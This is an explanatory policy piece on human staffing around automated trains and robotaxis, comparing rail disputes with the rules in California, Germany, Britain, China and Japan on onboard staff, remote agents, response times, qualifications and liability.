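Most current train staffing disputes in Britain are about removing the second person from a train that keeps its driver. The rail union RMT is fighting Chiltern Railways' plans to run East West Rail services with only a driver. It says the second person's role is critical to safety and also wants to protect train managers' jobs (RMT, *No driver-only operation on East West Rail protest*). *Rail staff set for two 24-hour strikes amid driver-only operation dispute* (Bestwick, 2026) reported the first planned strikes in September. The union called another for 12 November because the company still refused to guarantee the role (RMT, *Further strike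 action called on Chiltern against driver-only operation*).

Operators usually argue that drivers can close the doors safely using cameras, and that a train need not be cancelled when a second crew member is missing. Southern made this case in a long dispute that began in 2016. Britain's rail regulator accepted in 2017 that having drivers close the doors was safe with suitable equipment, procedures and staff training.

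Accidents give some support to both sides of the debate over onboard staff. RAIB's *Report 01/2026* (2026) describes an Elizabeth line train that dragged a passenger about 12 metres at Ealing Broadway after its doors closed on the person's hand. Another passenger and a member of staff pulled them free. This is a good argument for having staff nearby, but the staff member who helped worked on the platform, not the train. Staff also need to see the doors to prevent such accidents. RAIB's *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station* describes a DLR train whose onboard attendant could not see a coat caught in the door because the cameras were faulty.

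Irish drivers are discussing automation before any decision to introduce it. *Public transport drivers tease out how to respond* (Tranum, 2026) covered a union seminar in Dublin in September 2026. The government said it had no current plans to automate the city's trains, trams or buses. Early talks make it easier to agree on where people will work next. When Paris converted metro line 1 to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012, the operator moved the line's drivers to other lines and jobs.

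### Where the jobs went

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Guard on the London Underground | Disappeared by 2000, after drivers took over the doors |
| Driving | Became starting and watching at GoA 2, and occasional recovery work at GoA 3 and 4 |
| Looking after passengers | Stayed on board the DLR; shared between roaming stewards and stations in Copenhagen |
| Preventing falls onto the track | Platform doors on some lines; operators and station staff elsewhere |
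| Restarting a stopped train | Operator or attendant where there is one; otherwise the control centre and mobile staff |

### How far the railway record applies to roads

A railway is much easier to automate than a car. The track decides where the train goes, the signalling keeps other trains away, and a controller can cut the power. Platform doors keep people off the track, though Stratford's Jubilee line platforms had none. Even so, automatic trains may not detect things that a robotaxi must recognise. In 2008 a DLR train under computer control hit a steel drilling jig that engineers had left on the track and derailed, according to RAIB's *Report 16/2009* (2009). All 59 people on board got off safely. A robotaxi cannot rely on someone having cleared the street before it sets out, so a driverless metro's good safety record is little evidence that a car can manage without a driver.

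Staff on the Victoria line and the DLR made mistakes when automation stopped working and they had to combine incomplete information from a vehicle and a control room. Robotaxi agents and field crews face the same difficulty. They should practise handling faults together, including cases where the person at the vehicle describes the problem wrongly.

Attendants also cost more per passenger on smaller vehicles. If an attendant costs £30 an hour, the hourly cost per passenger is about 38p on a train carrying 80 people, £3.75 on a minibus carrying eight, and £30 in a robotaxi carrying one. A large automated bus could therefore carry an attendant, as DLR trains do, at a reasonable cost, but a robotaxi would lose much of its saving over an ordinary taxi.

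## Who must be qualified, present and answerable under the law

Few robotaxi companies would choose to pay for an attendant in every car, so the law often decides whether anyone is on board. Regulators also have to decide whether a person must be reachable, what that person must know, how fast they must respond, and who is liable when they make a mistake. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so the matter falls to states such as California. Germany, Britain, China and Japan have answered these questions differently.

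### People on board

California requires a person in the driver's seat only during the first stage of testing. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test an ordinary-sized vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety operator, then for another 50,000 miles without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Shuttles weighing up to 14,000 pounds can also carry the public if a public body or university runs the service or is a partner in it. They can carry at most 15 people, including any attendant (California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*). Full-size automated buses are therefore still illegal in California, even with staff on board.

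Germany has allowed vehicles with nobody on board since 2021, on routes or in areas that the authorities have approved. Japan has allowed them since April 2023, when an amendment to its Road Traffic Act took effect. In China, the Ministry of Transport's 2023 trial guidelines required a driver or safety operator on every automated bus. Taxis classed as fully automated could run without one in designated areas if the city government agreed.

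Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The safety drivers in Uber's London cars are therefore presumably still drivers in law, with a driver's liability. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots without safety drivers to spring 2026, under a permit scheme in the Act, and said the whole Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. A taxi-like service in London needs Transport for London's consent for its permit.

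### Proposals to require a human in the vehicle

Some politicians want to require a person on board. A Minneapolis proposal of September 2026 would do so, and Boston councillors made a similar proposal in 2025. California's AB 2286, a 2024 bill, would have required a safety operator in automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, whether they carried goods or passengers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246*, 2026).

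Supporters usually argue that a person makes the vehicle safer and that the rule protects jobs, but these are separate arguments that lead to different laws.

For robotaxis on city streets, preventing ordinary crashes is a weak reason to require a person on board. Waymo's cars, with no operator on board, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a safety operator who almost never has to intervene will struggle to stay alert. The safety argument is stronger for problems that injury figures leave out. Someone in the car could move it out of an ambulance's way, notice that a freeway lane is closed, or check whether a passenger is breathing. Only the first two require a person who can drive. A law aimed at safety would also limit the person's hours, specify what they must watch, and let a company remove them once its record was good enough.

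A law to protect jobs needs none of this, because it works as long as somebody is paid to be there. The large fall in frontline jobs in Kaplan and colleagues' model shows why drivers' unions take the threat seriously. But if a robotaxi gives two rides an hour and the person on board costs $30 an hour, the rule adds $15 to each ride. Passengers would pay this whether or not the person did anything useful, so a city should compare the rule with other ways of helping drivers, such as retraining or a levy on rides.

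When Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the truck bill in 2023, he said the state's regulators already had enough authority over safety, and told its labour agency to look into the effect on employment. The dispute has continued since California opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks. The California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, have vowed legal action against the new rules, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

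A regulator can also wait for evidence of a problem before requiring a person on board. The California DMV could previously do little except suspend or revoke a permit. It can now make a company put a test driver or support worker in its vehicles, or restrict its fleet size, hours, roads or weather conditions. The DMV's November 2026 order against Waymo stopped driverless cars from using freeways but still let specialists test there from the driver's seat. This approach seems a better way to protect the public than a permanent rule for every car, provided the regulator learns about problems promptly.

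### Somebody to contact, and how many

All five jurisdictions expect a company to have people who can deal with a driverless vehicle in trouble, but they define the job differently.

Germany calls this person the technical supervisor. If a car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a parked lorry forces it across a solid line, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve or reject. The car must also refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger someone, so German law requires a kind of check that American companies describe as a feature of their software. The supervisor can switch off the automated driving, and must contact the passengers when the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition. Nobody has to watch the car continuously. The main human task is to approve the car's own plan, and automation bias is most likely in this task.

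Japan divides the work between a supervisor, who sits in the vehicle or in a control room, and a second worker, who goes to the scene after a crash. Under Britain's Act, a company licensed as an operator will instead have general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during journeys with nobody in charge on board. Later regulations will set out the details.

China is the only one of the five to have set a national ratio. Its 2023 guidelines required at least one remote safety operator for every three fully automated taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February 2026 to run all 3,000 of its cars, but it had about 70. But Chinese companies have gone well beyond three cars per person. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it was moving towards 30 cars per person.

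A fixed ratio of cars to staff is easy to inspect, but three cars per person makes sense only if that person is watching them. For agents who wait for requests, the right number of cars per agent changes as the software improves. A fixed ratio would also give a company no reason to reduce the number of requests.

California lets each company decide how many remote agents it needs. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft before the rules were adopted, required companies to describe how they assign requests to agents and how they decide how many agents must be available. Companies also had to explain who would respond when a car reached a minimal risk condition, from where and how fast. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* extends the requirements for remote staff from testing to commercial services.

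The DMV can judge a staffing plan only if it knows how much help the cars need, and the new reports that companies must file may not show this. Companies must report a vehicle "immobilization" only when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Nearly all the long stops in the San Francisco blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not count, even if the car had waited half an hour for an agent. The DMV could close this gap by also collecting the number of requests for help and the longest waits.

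### Licences, training and the Philippines

California sets much stricter requirements for people who drive remotely than for those who give advice. The table combines the DMV's last draft and its reasons for the final changes with the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

| | Remote driver | Remote assistance agent |
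|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Any valid licence, including a foreign one |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No state minimum |
| Individual state permit | Yes | No |
| Training | Certified for each driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Limit on hours | Heavy commercial vehicles only | None |

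The DMV originally proposed a permit for agents too, and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported it. Companies objected that agents do not drive. The DMV accepted this and added that permits would be a burden because agents change jobs often. The argument is reasonable if a permit only gives the state a driving record to check. But in the Austin school bus case, the car broke the law because of an agent's answer, even though the agent wasn't driving. A state test of how well agents read recorded traffic scenes would address that risk more directly than a permit or a clean driving record.

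The lack of a limit on remote drivers' hours is harder to defend. The Assembly's paper points out that California taxi drivers cannot drive for more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break, while remote robotaxi drivers have no such limit. The DMV's draft required companies only to describe how they assess and reduce fatigue in remote drivers.

Foreign licences became a political issue in February 2026, when Waymo's safety chief told a Senate committee that the company had remote staff in the Philippines. Waymo has four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The senator's office found that about half of Waymo's agents work overseas and hold local rather than US driving licences. None of the other six companies has staff abroad. Motional was the only other company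 with agents who lacked a US licence, a few people who could not get one because of a physical disability.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a foreign licence cannot replace passing a US test, because traffic rules differ. It also raises the concern that foreign laws might protect data and networks less well. Objections have come from both parties. In a letter of 16 February, the Republican congressman Buddy Carter (2026) asked the transport secretary to investigate foreign-based staff, citing road safety and national security. Markey's office said it would introduce a bill setting standards for where agents work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is acceptable.

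Waymo says that every agent must hold a driving licence and pass checks of their driving history and criminal record. It also tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. Only its US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped car.

A US licence shows that its holder once passed a test on American traffic rules, and it lets an employer check their driving record. Aurora, which requires five years of driving history, says it requires a US licence so that it can check this record. Waymo can check driving histories abroad too, although the quality of the records may vary. It could also test its Philippine agents on American traffic rules, which would cost little.

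Neither side has shown that location affects how often agents make errors. The one well-documented error, in the Austin school bus case, came from an agent in Michigan. Waymo already measures its agents' accuracy, so a regulator could ask for the error rate at each centre on the same recorded scenes. If the Philippine centres were as accurate as the American ones, the remaining objections would be about security and jobs. California's DMV told the Assembly committee that it counts a foreign licence as valid, which settles the question in Waymo's favour there for now.

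Other countries disagree even more about what the job requires. Germany's 2022 ordinance required technical supervisors to be engineers or state-certified technicians, with training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. Japan doesn't require its supervisors to hold a driving licence, since they do not drive. An engineering qualification might help someone diagnose a fault, but it is a demanding requirement for deciding whether a car can pass a lorry. Japan's rule has the advantage of opening the work to people who can judge traffic well but cannot drive, like the few agents at Motional who cannot drive.

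### Thirty seconds to answer, thirty minutes to move

California sets the most exact response times, mainly for emergencies. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties began on 1 July 2026, requires each company to keep a telephone line for emergency officials. The DMV's rules require staff who know the car's situation to answer within 30 seconds. An official beside the car must be able to reach remote staff just as fast through a voice link. These staff must be able to immobilise the car or get it to move as the official directs.

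During the San Francisco blackout, one of the city's callers spent 53 minutes on hold, which would now break the 30-second rule for answering calls. The rule does not ensure that the car moves promptly, though. A company would comply if a remote worker answered in ten seconds, even if the car then blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes while the worker waited for a field crew.

Emergency officials can also order cars out of an area. According to CalMatters' digest of the law, companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid it. Clearing the area can take longer, since a car needs about four minutes to drive a mile at 15 mph, and more in a traffic jam.

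A second law is Senate Bill 1246, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). It allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires operators to provide more support from 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

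The June version of the bill required companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call and to dispatch "local incident technicians", who would travel to the car. The DMV would set reasonable arrival times, and the technicians had to work for the manufacturer or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance thought this number might be arbitrary, because a small towing firm nearby could sometimes clear the road sooner. It also warned that the definition of a fleet-wide emergency was so broad that companies might flood dispatchers with notices about minor faults.

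Germany requires its technical supervisors to act without undue delay but doesn't specify a number of seconds. This is more flexible than a fixed limit, since some questions take longer to answer than others, but it is harder to enforce. A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting one time limit for answering emergency officials, another for clearing the road, and none for ordinary requests. Agents then wouldn't have to rush an answer about a school bus when the car can safely wait.

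### Penalties and damages

Police who stop a driverless car have nobody to ticket. Officers in San Bruno, California, had this problem in September 2025 when they pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Under California's AB 1777, police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

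The notice is weaker than a ticket. It has no set penalty, and the Assembly's paper says it is unclear what the DMV will do with the notices. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on the company to report its own violations. A human driver pays a fine and can lose their licence after repeated offences. The DMV could use its new powers in a similar way by publishing how many notices would lead to a restriction on the fleet. The risk of a restriction would probably worry a large company more than SB 1246's fines. Under that law's obstruction penalty, the 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout could have cost Waymo at most $10,000.

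California requires manufacturers to show that they can pay damages to victims through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Employers are generally liable for mistakes that employees make at work, so a victim of an agent's bad advice would normally sue the company. Using a contractor in another country could make it harder to establish who employed the agent and who controlled their work.

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries even without fault, and the compulsory insurance must cover the technical supervisor. British insurers must compensate the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Japan makes the vehicle's operator liable unless it can prove that neither carelessness nor a defect caused the harm. Liability in China depends partly on local rules. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays and can then claim against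 the maker if the car was defective.

All of these arrangements allow an injured person to be compensated without first proving whether the agent, the software or the network was at fault. That dispute can take years and depends on logs that only the company holds.

### When the nearest worker takes the blame

In criminal cases, prosecutors look for a person whose carelessness they can prove. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, argues that the worker nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failure, even when they had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

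In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the crash in Tempe. The following year a grand jury charged the safety operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The safety driver was partly at fault because she had been watching a television show instead of the road. But Uber had removed two safeguards against that inattention, and investigators also blamed its weak oversight. The law dealt much more easily with one person's inattention than with a series of management decisions, each with a business or engineering reason. Prosecutors later pursued the robotaxi company Cruise for giving federal investigators a false report about the crash in which its car dragged a woman, but not for the crash itself. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $500,000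 criminal fine.

Remote agents could face the same problem. Suppose an agent ten hours into a shift, working from a blurred picture and an ambiguous question, clears a car to pass a school bus, and the car hits a child. The log records that the agent clicked "No", but it may not record that the company had too few people on duty or that other agents had misread similar pictures. Investigators would need the screen recording, the roster, the queue at that moment and the record of earlier errors, and a regulator should require companies to keep all of them.

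Under Britain's Act, a person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how an approved vehicle drives while it is driving itself, though they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must respond to a takeover request. A similar rule could protect remote staff who followed their training and used the tools the company gave them. It should not cover someone who was drunk or watching television, because people who can send a car into danger need a reason to take care. Managers should have a comparable duty for staffing and tools, because otherwise the easiest person to prosecute will usually be the remote worker who gave the command.

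The table sets out the main rules for vehicles with no driver on board.

| Jurisdiction | Must anyone be on board? | Must anyone be reachable? | Qualifications | Response time | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, after testing with a safety operator | Yes; no fixed ratio | Valid licence and training for agents; stricter rules for remote drivers | 30 seconds for emergency officials; two minutes to direct cars out of a closed area | Manufacturer receives traffic notices and must be able to pay damages |
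| Germany | No, in approved areas | Yes, a technical supervisor; no fixed ratio | Engineer or certified technician, with a driving licence (2022 ordinance) | Without undue delay | Keeper, with insurance that also covers the supervisor |
| Britain | No, under a pilot permit or the full Act | Yes, through a licensed operator under the full Act | Left to regulations and licence conditions | Left to regulations and licence conditions | Insurer pays first, then recovers from whoever was responsible |
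| China | Yes on buses; no for fully automated taxis in designated areas (2023 guidelines) | Yes, at least one person per three such taxis | Training by the operator | Left to the operator's emergency plan | Varies; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager, who can claim against the maker |
| Japan | No, with a permit | Yes, a supervisor, plus someone to attend crashes | Training; no driving licence needed | Immediately after a crash; no general limit in seconds | Vehicle's operator, unless it disproves carelessness and defects |
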